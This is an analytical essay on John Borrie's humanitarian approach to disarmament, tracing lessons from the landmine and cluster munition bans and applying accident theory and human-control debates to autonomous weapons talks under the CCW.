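# John Borrie's humanitarian approach to disarmament and its bearing on autonomous weapons

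## Borrie's idea of disarmament as humanitarian action

John Borrie is a New Zealand disarmament specialist who has worked as a diplomat, for the Red Cross, and for many years as a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. He argues that talks on limiting weapons go better when governments start from the harm the weapons do to people instead of considering only the balance between states. This approach, usually called humanitarian disarmament, is one Borrie drew from the negotiations that led to bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. He later worked on autonomous weapons and the accidents they might cause. It is hard to say how much of the experience with mines and cluster munitions applies to autonomous weapons, partly because Borrie has mostly written about the two subjects separately.

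Borrie came to disarmament as a practitioner, as the introduction to Borrie and Martin Randin's *Alternative Approaches in Multilateral Decision Making* (2005) recounts. From 1999 to 2002 he was deputy head of New Zealand's disarmament mission in Geneva, where he took part in follow-up work on the mine ban and helped draft a UN programme of action against the illicit trade in small arms. He then spent several months at UNIDIR on a global survey of explosive remnants of war, which are munitions left unexploded or abandoned after fighting. Landmine Action, a British campaign group, published the survey, and negotiators drew on it in treaty talks in June 2003. He next worked for about a year and a half in the mines and arms unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In 2004 he returned to UNIDIR to lead the project Disarmament as Humanitarian Action. He later became the institute's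 chief of research, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. He has since returned to government, and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) lists him as Special Adviser on Disarmament at New Zealand's foreign ministry in Wellington.

### The weapons and the law

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge, buried or laid on the ground, that goes off when a person steps on it or touches a wire. A farmer can set it off as easily as a soldier, and it can stay live for decades after the army that laid it has left. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets over a wide area. The spread endangers civilians during the attack. Some bomblets fail to explode on landing and lie in fields and villages, where they behave much like mines. Both weapons therefore go on killing people and keeping them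 off their land long after a war ends.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Borrie defines humanitarian action as activity that stems from the rules or principles of IHL. He connects it to disarmament through arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat's argument that combatants may break rules of conduct under the pressure of battle, so a prohibited weapon remains a danger as long as it is in an arsenal.

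The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adds rules on particular weapons, including incendiary weapons, mines and blinding lasers. Its member states meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. States also discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW. When New Zealand announced its policy on these weapons in 2021, its disarmament minister, Phil Twyford, described them in Newshub's *New Zealand Government pushes for international ban on 'killer robots'* as systems that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". UNIDIR's *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* places weapons on a spectrum from remotely piloted aircraft, through automatic and automated systems, to fully autonomous ones.

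### People as well as states

In the opening chapter of Borrie and Martin Randin's *Disarmament as Humanitarian Action* (2006), the second book from the UNIDIR project, Borrie wants arms negotiators to ask what a weapon means for the security of individuals and communities, as well as for the security of states, their traditional concern. A general may judge a minefield by whether it slows an invasion, while people in the village next to it worry about who will walk there in ten years' time. Borrie sees both as security concerns and thinks a negotiator who considers only the general's has missed part of the problem.

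The idea draws on "human security", a term that the UN Development Programme popularised in its 1994 *Human Development Report*, which listed seven components, from food and health to political security. Borrie is wary of the term. In the 2005 volume he cites a survey of 21 scholars whose definitions included "a concept in search of relevance", and he accepts the criticism that the broader the definition, the less useful it is to anyone drafting a treaty. He keeps the change of viewpoint, presenting it as a supplement to national security, which he expects to remain relevant for as long as states do. But he complains that governments too often play national security as a "trump card" to shut down debate, even over matters such as rules of procedure, and he wants diplomats to test each such claim against a broader range of concerns.

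The more practical half of Borrie's argument concerns who takes part in negotiations and what they know. The case against mines began with people who dealt with the injuries, such as the ICRC surgeons who published data on mine wounds from 1989 onwards. Deminers and survivors later spoke directly to negotiators. Borrie quotes Don Hubert, a member of the Canadian delegation to the mine ban talks, as saying that campaigners could "consistently trump military experts" by pointing to the gap between the theory of mine warfare and its practice. An army's manual might call for minefields to be marked and mapped, but deminers knew what minefields were like in practice. Borrie adds that treating mines as a humanitarian problem weakened the usual split between rich and poor countries and gave donors and mine-affected states a shared analysis, which brought in money for clearance.

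Others had used the phrase "disarmament as humanitarian action" and called for data before Borrie did. UNIDIR used the phrase for a meeting in 2000 and published the talks, by Jessen-Petersen, Griffiths and Forsberg, as *Disarmament as Humanitarian Action* (2001). At that meeting, Martin Griffiths, then director of the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Geneva, urged aid organisations to go beyond anecdotes and work with disarmament experts to collect evidence on small arms.

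Borrie's own contribution is to explain why negotiators need such help. He thinks that blaming stalled talks on a "lack of political will", as diplomats like to do, explains about as much as calling the weather a product of the forces of nature. He instead treats negotiators as a "community of practice", a group with shared habits, some formal, like voting rules and regional groupings, and some informal, like working lunches. Nobody designed all of these habits, and some of them unintentionally obstruct agreement. Turnover makes them hard to notice. Most postings last three to four years, and in about a decade of following the talks Borrie had watched almost three "generations" of diplomats pass through Geneva and New York. Those who leave seldom write down what they learned, except in cables that stay secret for years, so newcomers inherit the procedures without knowing how they came about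 or whether they ever worked. Field workers and researchers who stay with one subject can supply some of that knowledge.

Borrie acted on this diagnosis. In 2009 he explained on Disarmament Insight, a blog he contributed to, that his history of the cluster munition ban, *Unacceptable Harm*, grew out of a proposal he made to Norway in 2007. He said nobody had written a full narrative of the mine ban talks and myths were filling the gap, so he wanted someone to record the cluster munition talks as they happened.

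In 2006, Borrie claimed only that where disarmament had made limited progress over the previous decade, humanitarian approaches tended to accompany it. His cases are the mine ban, a 2003 CCW protocol on explosive remnants of war and, to a lesser extent, the small arms programme. A correlation across three cases does not establish that humanitarian input makes talks succeed. The causation could partly run the other way, since governments already inclined to reach an agreement may be more willing to listen to aid workers. Evidence of harm was evidently not always enough to produce agreement in the CCW, where any state could refuse to act on it. UNIDIR's summary of the 2005 volume notes that the CCW had made no progress on anti-vehicle mines or cluster munitions despite mounting evidence of the harm they did.

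Borrie also acknowledges that the theory played only a small part in the successes. He took part in some of these processes as a government official, and he doubts that human security ideas did more than inform negotiators who already favoured them. Christian Ruge, a Norwegian researcher who had worked on landmine policy for an aid organisation, agrees in the next chapter of the 2006 volume. He writes that the mine ban talks moved too fast for conceptual reflection and that practice justified the concept afterwards. The data and the people who brought it seem to have mattered more.

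Borrie's approach is harder to apply to weapons that have not yet done much harm. Hubert argued that the widespread use of mines had produced the evidence against them. Borrie acknowledges in his 2005 chapter that humanitarian approaches had made far less progress on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, because states keep these programmes secret and have used the weapons too rarely for anyone to survey the effects. He does point to one preventive model, the ICRC's 2002 appeal to scientists and governments against the hostile use of biology. The appeal borrowed its method from public health, where officials assess and reduce a risk before an outbreak. Borrie saw this as a distinctively humanitarian response that did not have to wait for casualties. In 2005 the campaign was promising but had not produced a treaty.

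### Two mistakes about the mine ban

By 2006 Borrie had noticed diplomats and campaigners settling into two opposite views of the mine ban, and he thought both were wrong.

Enthusiasts took the Ottawa Process, the negotiation outside the UN that produced the landmine ban, as a template. They believed it was a new kind of diplomacy and that future partnerships between governments and civil society would look the same, led by another global campaign. Borrie traces this partly to the euphoria of 1997, when the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize. Williams herself had said that the campaign's strength lay in its loose structure of independent organisations, which Borrie reads as advice to adapt rather than copy the campaign's outward form.

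Sceptics called the mine ban a one-off. Many of Borrie's colleagues told him that mines were "special" because anyone could see that the harm they did far outweighed their military value. He agrees about the harm, at least for the way armies and rebels were using mines in internal wars, but he objects to the further claim that mines had no military value at all. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States cited military utility as their reason for staying outside the treaty, though he concedes that some of this may have been rationalisation. Calling mines useless also weakens the ban as a precedent, because giving up a worthless weapon shows nothing about weapons that armies want to keep. If states instead gave up a useful weapon because it did too much harm to people, the same reasoning could apply to other weapons.

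Borrie's position lies between these views. He holds that the circumstances of the mine ban will not recur, but that negotiators can still learn from it. His example is the CCW, which has applied similar procedures to weapons as different as incendiaries and blinding lasers. The example is fairly weak. Few would deny that a procedure used for one weapon can be used for another, and the example gives little evidence of whether it will work as well for the second. Borrie weakens it further by granting, in a parenthesis, that there is "undeniable merit" in the view that states restrict weapons in the CCW more willingly once they think the weapon's usefulness has passed, is declining or will never be crucial. His account of the 1925 ban on using poison gas supports the same view. Public disgust mattered a good deal, but it coincided with a military judgement that gas had brought the warring armies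 little strategic advantage.

The cluster munition ban in 2008 gave Borrie's argument better support than anything available in 2006. It followed the spirit of the mine ban, was also negotiated outside the UN forums, and covered weapons that several major military powers wanted to keep. It disproved the sceptics' strong claim that nothing like the mine ban could happen again. Their weaker claim still stands, that a humanitarian case may achieve less when a weapon is harder to do without, particularly with the states that own most of the stock.

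### Rieff and the realists

Borrie considers an objection from within the humanitarian world. In *A Bed for the Night* (2002), the American writer David Rieff argued that humanitarians had overreached by taking on causes such as human rights and development, and had let the major powers co-opt humanitarianism. He observed that international humanitarian law was more advanced in the mid-1990s than ever before, yet was of no practical use in preventing mass killing in Rwanda. In Yugoslavia, the big military powers intervened only when Western governments saw their own interests at stake. If Rieff is right, disarmament negotiators have little reason to borrow from humanitarianism.

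Borrie says he shares Rieff's disquiet about which crises get attention, and he neither rebuts the charge nor offers a simple cure. He responds that suffering and insecurity spread more easily than people in rich countries imagine, so helping to prevent them is "enlightened self-interest". He takes the phrase from Jody Williams, who argued at a 2005 UNIDIR debate that Franklin Roosevelt saved America for the rich by giving the poor enough to live on.

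This only partly answers Rieff. Rieff complains that the interests of the powerful decide whose suffering counts, and Borrie accepts this but hopes to widen those interests. The hope is reasonable where harm does spread. Small arms move from war to war, and the 2005 volume cites rifles from Vietnam that turned up in Central America more than thirty years later. But mines stay where they are laid, so the mine ban, Borrie's best case, is one of the harder cases to explain by danger reaching the rich. States may have joined for reasons closer to plain compassion or concern for their reputation. Borrie could have answered Rieff better with Goldblat's point about arsenals. Rieff's examples concern the failure of laws and outside powers to restrain killers in the middle of a war. A disarmament treaty removes a weapon before the war begins, so it matters less whether the governments that signed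 it had pure motives.

The other objection comes from realism, the theory of international relations which holds that states put survival and power first because no authority stands above them. Borrie calls realist approaches "very persuasive" and says that many of the diplomats he has worked with share them without saying so. He replied in 2006 that realism fits dealings between states well enough but copes badly with epidemics, terrorism, arms trafficking and computer viruses, where much depends on what individuals and small groups intend. This is fair, but it does not challenge realism on the weapons that states build to fight other states. Many autonomous weapons would be of that kind, though this is an inference from Borrie's argument that he does not draw himself.

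Borrie's doctoral thesis, *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08* (2012), uses the cluster munition ban to test realist theories that explain agreements by material power. On 30 May 2008, 107 countries adopted the ban in Dublin, against the preferences of the most powerful states. Borrie argues, based on nearly 90 interviews as well as documents and his own notes, that this happened because governments changed their minds about how reliable and useful the weapon was and how badly it hurt civilians. Campaigners and international organisations drove much of that change by collecting and interpreting evidence.

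Borrie's thesis contains evidence that the United States took the treaty seriously. He writes that leaked American diplomatic cables support the view that it manufactured worries about military interoperability, the ability of allied forces to fight side by side, to slow its allies' progress towards a ban. A government that thought the treaty meant nothing would be unlikely to do this. The evidence counts against the realist answer that a treaty without the strongest states is a blip, as Borrie reports rationalist theories would treat it. The thesis therefore seriously weakens the claim that only the preferences of great powers matter, but it does not show that a humanitarian case can bring those powers into a treaty, which was the harder part of the realist objection.

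### What Borrie has said about autonomous weapons

The 2005 and 2006 volumes do not discuss autonomous weapons. When Borrie looks ahead to new technology in them, he writes about the life sciences. In his December 2009 posts on Disarmament Insight, he applies the lessons of the cluster munition ban to the use of explosive weapons and the protection of civilians from them. The 2012 thesis lists "humanitarian disarmament" as a keyword, and its abstract mentions implications for "other international efforts aimed at controlling means of armed violence", but none of its chapter or section headings refers to autonomous weapons. UNIDIR's 2016 paper on accidents with autonomous weapons, in turn, does not cite the landmine or cluster munition campaigns.

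Borrie's humanitarian approach and the subject of autonomous weapons come closest together in a short speech he gave in Geneva to the *Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Borrie, 2023). He said New Zealand wanted limits in place before autonomous weapons came into wide use, and compared acting only afterwards to parking "an ambulance at the bottom of the cliff". He called for a mix of binding prohibitions and regulation, and appealed to humanitarian law, ethics and "the dictates of public conscience". This language resembles that of his 2006 chapter, but he did not mention mines, cluster munitions or human security, and he presented the position as a "national view". New Zealand had announced its policy in 2021, and another of its diplomats, Nicholas Clutterbuck, has described support for prohibition and regulation as the country's long-standing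 position. The speech is therefore weak evidence of what Borrie would derive from his own framework.

Other writers have made the connection explicitly. In an article on what she calls humanitarian security regimes, Denise Garcia groups "killer robots" with incendiary weapons and the use of explosive weapons in populated areas. She thanks Borrie, among other colleagues, for his comments.

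## Accidents and the limits of human control

Borrie approached autonomous weapons through the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners and diplomats were already using. Article 36, a British campaign group, coined it in 2013, according to UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014). A group of experts on robot arms control had already warned in 2010 of losing human control, and the US Department of Defense used the words in a 2012 directive. Article 36 called more specifically for meaningful control over each individual attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with moving the idea to the centre of the debate.

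### What control asks of a person

In UNIDIR's account, an operator who presses a button controls the weapon only if both the operator and the commander understand what it does and what else is in the target area. They may also need to limit where and for how long it operates, and it has to behave predictably there. An officer who sends a weapon after tanks on a stretch of road would want to know what it might mistake for a tank, who else uses the road and when the weapon will switch itself off. The law on mines already sets time limits of this kind. The 1907 Hague Convention restricts how long unanchored sea mines may stay active, and CCW rules do the same for anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance.

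States have never agreed on how directly a person must control a weapon. Some take control to mean that an operator approves every target. Others think designers can provide enough control in advance by building a weapon that works reliably without anyone approving each shot. UNIDIR doubted that diplomats needed a precise definition of control, since humanitarian law does not define "unnecessary suffering" either.

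Most of the debate tied human control to legal responsibility, because humanitarian law places its obligations on people. Article 36's director, Thomas Nash, told diplomats in his *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014* that commanders must judge the legality of attacks case by case. If a weapon picks its own target, no commander has judged that attack, and it is hard to say who is responsible if it is unlawful. Scholars call this a "responsibility gap". Human control seems the obvious way to close it. In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Human Rights Watch wrote that requiring such control "would resolve many of the moral and legal concerns".

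### Borrie's question about safety

Much of this argument assumes that the weapon works. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), UNIDIR's invitation to an event in Geneva that April, similarly criticised discussion of risk for concentrating on the legal and ethical problems of systems that function as their designers intended. Borrie had been looking at how such systems could fail since at least October 2014. The programme for UNIDIR's New York event *Weapons, technology and human control* (2014) gave him fifteen minutes to speak on catastrophic accidents in complex systems as a safety aspect of meaningful human control.

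A month later, Borrie (2014) applied the same ideas to nuclear weapons in *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for a conference in Vienna on their humanitarian impacts. He argued that understanding those impacts includes asking how likely a detonation is. Supporters of deterrence sometimes point out that no nuclear weapon has gone off in a populated area since 1945. Borrie answered with the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb's story of a turkey whose trust in the people who feed it grows with every meal until the day before Thanksgiving. He also discussed near misses. In 1961 an American bomber jettisoned two nuclear bombs over North Carolina, and one began its detonation sequence. A single low-voltage switch stopped it after every other safety system had failed.

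The paper does not discuss autonomous weapons, but in it Borrie himself connects humanitarian disarmament to the study of accidents. He argues that when there is little evidence of harm from nuclear weapons because they have seldom hurt anyone, near misses and the record of other dangerous technologies can partly substitute for casualties. Extending this argument to autonomous weapons is an inference, though an easy one given the talk he had just delivered in New York.

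Borrie returned to autonomous weapons at the Geneva event on 11 April 2016, the day Human Rights Watch published its paper on control. In his slides, *Unintentional risks* (Borrie, 2016), he defined unintentional risks as those that arise when weapons do not behave as their designers and operators intended. He asked whether meaningful human control had a safety dimension, and whether apportioning responsibility was enough.

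In December UNIDIR published a much fuller version of the argument, *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). UNIDIR issued the paper in its own name and accepted sole responsibility for the views in it. It thanks Borrie in one footnote as one of 14 participants in an expert meeting, and cites his 2014 talk in another. In a later catalogue, UNIDIR (2021) names no author for this paper or for any of its others on the subject. The paper overlaps considerably with Borrie's own work. Both the paper and his slides contain nearly the same remark, that apportioning responsibility "takes us so far", and both reproduce a table that he had already used in *A Limit to Safety*. He very probably influenced the paper, but that does not make him its author.

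### Normal accidents

The table comes from Scott Sagan, who studied accidents in the American nuclear arsenal. It compares two schools of thought about dangerous technology. The pessimistic school follows the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who coined the terms "normal accident" and "system accident". Perrow started from the fact that parts fail all the time in almost any system. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see or understand quickly. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators did not believe some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could work.

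Whether such a muddle becomes a disaster depends on how tightly coupled the system is, meaning how little slack there is between its parts. On 3 June 1980 a computer chip failed at the headquarters of North American air defence, and the computers reported a massive Soviet missile attack. Staff had enough time to establish that the alarm was false. If the computers had been able to launch missiles without human approval, the chip failure could have started a war.

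The optimistic school, high reliability theory, holds that a well-run organisation can operate even very dangerous technology safely. Its supporters recommend constant training, backups for important parts, freedom for people on the spot to respond to surprises, and learning from mistakes. They can point to aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives an even better example. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme, SUBSAFE, and by 2003 had lost only one more, which the programme had not certified.

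Sagan's table pairs each of these recommendations with a reason for doubt. Backups make a system harder to understand, organisations cannot rehearse events that nobody has imagined, and people who fear blame report their mistakes unreliably. Borrie sides with the pessimists on nuclear weapons and cites cases in which other aims took priority over safety. In the 1970s, the US Air Force resisted fitting extra safety devices to its warheads because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons.

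Almost any system fails eventually if people use it enough, so when Perrow's followers call accidents "inevitable", this proves less than it seems to. If a system has a probability *p* of failing at each use, and the failures are independent, the probability of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in 10,000, this is about 63% after 10,000 uses and over 99% after 50,000. The important questions for policy are how often failures happen and how much damage each one does, and SUBSAFE shows that an organisation can greatly change how often they happen.

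Autonomous weapons look worse than submarines on both counts. Scharre doubts that the discipline of one small naval community could spread to every force in every country that might buy such weapons, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones. Failures would also be linked, because weapons of the same type can share a fault that makes many of them go wrong at once.

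### The bus on the road

Combining two separate examples from UNIDIR's 2016 paper shows what this means for an operator. Suppose an army clears a weapon to fire on any unidentified vehicle moving along a road, because its intelligence officers believe that only enemy traffic uses it. An hour after launch, people start to flee a nearby town. A bus full of civilians turns onto the road, followed by an ambulance. The commander has imposed radio silence to keep an attack secret, so the operator cannot see the bus or call the weapon off.

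Every component here works. An order this loose would be hard to reconcile with the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, but a narrower one can fail in the same way when the situation changes after the order is written.

Writing about the technology of 2016, UNIDIR expected machine learning to make such changes harder to handle. A learned system picks up patterns from examples, and those patterns may not hold in a new setting, a problem AI researchers call distributional shift. UNIDIR repeated a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network that was meant to recognise tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. It also wrote that nobody could formally prove how a learned system would behave, and that methods for interpreting such systems were at an early stage.

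*Known Unknowns*, a 2021 study that UNIDIR summarises in its catalogue, considers the data that autonomous systems rely on. Conditions in war change and enemies interfere, so a system will often meet conditions that differ from those of its tests, and some of its failures will be "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Better methods of verification and interpretation could help engineers find faults before an army deploys the weapon, but would not help an operator who has no communications link to it.

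The commander had a sensible reason for the radio silence. UNIDIR argues that safety always competes with other objectives, and that a commander may value surprise above the ability to monitor a weapon. Commanders may not even want their weapons to be very predictable, since an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. This is awkward for advocates of meaningful human control, who count predictability as part of what makes control possible.

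If the commander lifts the radio silence and the weapon has to wait for approval before each shot, the operator becomes a backup. UNIDIR warns that backups can cause accidents, because they add parts that interact in unexpected ways and because people take more risks when they think something will catch their mistakes. Aerospace research has also found that automation can increase an operator's mental workload while leaving the operator less aware of what the system is doing.

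Suppose an operator has correctly approved forty targets that day. The next is a blurred shape labelled "hostile", and the operator has a few seconds to decide. Most people would be inclined to approve it. Psychologists call this automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer and not to look for evidence against it. The designers also influenced the decision, since they chose what appears on the screen, how long the operator has and what error rate was acceptable. UNIDIR makes the general point that such choices reflect the values of the people who make them.

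If the operator approves and the bus burns, an inquiry will find the operator's name on the authorisation, so on paper there is no responsibility gap. UNIDIR objects that operators and designers could become "designated scapegoats for systems they cannot reasonably understand, let alone control". Punishing the operator would also do little to prevent the next accident, because the next operator would have the same screen and the same few seconds to decide. The objection is convincing where a person had no real chance to notice the mistake. It is less convincing where better training or a clearer display would have given them that chance, and then the officials who declined to pay for it bear some of the responsibility.

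### The case for human-machine teams

Scharre, who took part in UNIDIR's expert meeting and thanks Borrie for comments on his own report, accepts that accidents will happen but still wants a person in the loop wherever possible. He asks how much damage a weapon can do once it starts to go wrong, before someone stops it. A weapon that waits for approval makes one mistake at a time, while a fully autonomous weapon with the same fault could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

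He compares the person to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a financial market. This is a good answer to UNIDIR's worry about backups. A second sensor adds another part to a system that is already hard to understand, whereas a pause for approval adds slack, which in Perrow's terms keeps a small failure from spreading.

Scharre also describes cases in which people did what machines would not have done. In April 1999 an American crew over Serbia was steering a missile towards what they had been told was a radar. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer ditched the missile in a field. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles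 and reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

Petrov's case complicates the pessimists' argument, because the near misses they cite as proof of danger are often also cases of a person stepping in. UNIDIR concedes this when it credits the "intuition and initiative" of individuals with averting nuclear disaster. But Petrov could doubt the warning without any information the system lacked, because an attack with only five missiles made no sense. The operator watching the road has no such clue, since one more vehicle on a busy road is not unusual.

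On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air defence battery misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as a missile. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft also failed. The battery could not fire without human approval, but the operator gave it, and the Tornado's crew died. A US Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

After that the army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April a battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, and the operator brought the system to "ready". The operator either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode, so this amounted to an order to fire. Its missile killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. The standby safeguard had contributed to the accident, much as UNIDIR would expect.

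These two mistakes made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, but 11 engagements are too few to give a reliable rate, and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over the same period. Two investigations are also not enough to separate automation bias from poor training or a bad display. That would take an experiment in which some operators received wrong advice from a machine and others did not. The Patriot cases do show that a trained person with formal authority over each shot can fail to stop a wrong one.

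Scharre draws a different lesson from these accidents. The operators did not prevent the errors, but people could halt the system afterwards, and a fully autonomous Patriot might have shot down many more friendly aircraft. He thinks the remedy is to divide the work better between people and machines. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, automatically tracks friendly aircraft and blocks fire around them, while a person checks each target before the system fires. This depends on operators taking an active part, and Scharre warns that without suitable training and culture, the person is in the loop "in name only".

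His comparison with chess has held up less well. In 2016 he wrote that teams of people and computers played better than either alone. But he added in a footnote that people contributed nothing when they had only 30 to 60 seconds per move, and that he expected this limit to rise as computers improved. The footnote is more relevant than the claim to an operator who has a few seconds to judge a vehicle.

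Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are making different comparisons, and they can both be right. Scharre shows that a weapon with a person in the loop is usually safer than the same weapon without one. UNIDIR argues that this may still not be safe enough to justify deploying it, and that human-machine teams are insufficient "on their own". Scharre also addresses the radio silence with a "fail-safe" rule, under which a weapon that loses contact may attack only targets that a person has already approved. The rule would have spared the bus, but it would also let real enemy vehicles through, and commanders may not always accept that.

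### The wording in Geneva

The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons has dropped the word "meaningful", and the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft that the group's chair revised between sessions, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* explains that in that version the chair moved the idea from the part on existing humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch did not object to the new term, but complained that the draft did not clearly prohibit weapons that inherently lack such control and that the chair had deleted a requirement for the weapons' effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable".

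By July 2026 the group's draft report included a requirement of this sort. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes paragraph 36 of the draft as requiring human judgement and control and setting out practical measures for exercising it. Paragraphs 38 and 39 cover testing, including in realistic and variable conditions, and require the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC calls these requirements essential to making human control meaningful. Borrie had asked in 2016 whether control had a safety dimension, and the draft connects control with safety. There is no sign that his question led to this, and UNIDIR's 2014 paper on control had already listed predictability among the conditions for it.

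The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September, and its chair presented the result to a preparatory meeting the following week, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). It is less clear how much the states agreed on. In a statement also transcribed by the United Nations, Türkiye said that the report's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use. On that reading, the operator who keeps radio silence may be within the rules.

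The July wording also does not fully rule out the accident on the road. A weapon can identify, select and engage vehicles exactly as its designers predicted and still hit a bus, because predicting how a weapon will function is not enough to predict the results of using it. Paragraph 32 of the draft partly addresses this by prohibiting use where commanders cannot anticipate and limit a weapon's effects as the law requires. The ICRC wants to go further and restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time, then returns to carrying ordinary passengers before the weapon strikes. This restriction appeared in earlier drafts but not in the July draft. It is especially attractive after the Patriot cases because it protects the passengers without relying on a tired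 operator to notice them.

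## Precaution and who must prove a weapon acceptable

If operators will not catch every mistake, someone has to decide whether a weapon is safe enough to own. Normally the army that wants the weapon decides, and critics then have to show that the weapon does too much harm. In *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), Borrie recounts how the states that negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions reversed this burden of proof, so that those who wanted to keep a weapon had to show that its effects were acceptable.

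### A ban with blanks in it

In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo promised to ban "cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", but did not say which ones those were. Several European governments expected to scrap their older stock and keep the rest. The British coined the term "dumb cluster munitions" for the ones they meant to give up. The first discussion text, in May, seemed to support that expectation. It used the term "prohibited cluster munition", which suggested that other kinds would be permitted.

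The text that Austria circulated before a conference in Vienna that December dropped the phrase "unacceptable harm". It banned cluster munitions under all circumstances and defined them as munitions that release explosive submunitions, or bomblets. The words "It does not mean the following" came next, above three lettered lines that contained only dots. A government that wanted to keep a weapon now had to argue for excluding it from the definition.

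Campaigners no longer had to agree on which weapons were acceptable. They could ask the weapons' owners for evidence and point out its flaws. Nash, then coordinator of the Cluster Munition Coalition, had urged the organising governments to take this approach because states seeking exceptions would have to "provide a higher level of evidence to justify their claims".

Borrie reports that Brian Rappert and Richard Moyes, who were close to the campaign, later called this a breakthrough because it applied the precautionary principle, which came from health and environmental policy, to a weapon. The mild form of the principle holds that uncertainty about a serious danger does not justify inaction. The stronger form requires whoever wants to introduce something potentially dangerous to show that it is safe. Moyes was not a neutral judge, since he had argued the coalition's case on the definition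 in the negotiating room, but the history of one bomblet supports his view.

The Israeli-made M-85 bomblet had a mechanism to destroy itself if it failed to explode on landing, and its defenders relied on a failure rate of about 1%. Norwegian People's Aid, the Norwegian defence scientist Ove Dullum and a British bomb disposal expert studied M-85s that Israel had fired into southern Lebanon in 2006 and found a rate of around 10%. At an earlier meeting, someone had asked Dullum why Norway did not test its bomblets in more realistic conditions. He answered that doing so regularly would create a big problem with unexploded bombs. At the same meeting, a Swiss official who had to explain why Switzerland trusted its own M-85s eventually admitted that it was because the Swiss had assembled them.

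Some diplomats and officers later complained that the Lebanon study had too small a sample, or that the war there was unusual. Borrie writes that they never developed adequate counter-arguments. Under the old arrangement, doubts about the study would have been enough to protect the weapon.

### The exception for sensor-fuzed weapons

The treaty still allows a few advanced weapons. The German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS are artillery shells that each release two submunitions. As each submunition descends, its sensors search the ground for an armoured vehicle, and it fires if they detect one. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition of this kind only if it meets all five of the article's conditions.

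To fall outside the ban, a weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions. The F.1, a French shell that was banned, held 63 and scattered them over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres. A low number prevents this kind of saturation and limits how many duds a shell can leave behind.

Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, about 16 times the weight of an F.1 submunition. Norway had proposed a minimum of five kilograms and Australia three. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which targets vehicles in a similar way, fell under the ban because its submunitions were too numerous and too light.

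Each submunition must also be able to detect and engage a single target object, rather than explode wherever it lands. The last two conditions deal with duds. A submunition that finds no target must destroy itself electronically, and if that fails, it must deactivate itself, for example when its battery runs down. The M-85's mechanical self-destruct device did not meet these conditions.

The lawyer Riordan, in *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a note for the UN's legal library, considers it clear that such weapons do not produce the effects that the treaty was meant to prevent. Many states at the talks had wanted no exceptions. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who chaired the discussions on the definition, put these states under the same pressure as the weapons' owners. He planned to ask them, "Can you point to problems that have arisen from this weapon?" The European shells had no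 real combat record, so these states had few problems to cite.

For these shells, part of the burden of proof moved back to the critics, and the absence of casualties counted in the weapon's favour. Austria and some others proposed extra measures to review such weapons, but the Irish president of the conference left these measures out of the final text. The treaty was much less precautionary about a new kind of weapon that had not hurt people than about a kind that already had. This makes it a weaker precedent for autonomous weapons than the phrase "reversed burden of proof" suggests.

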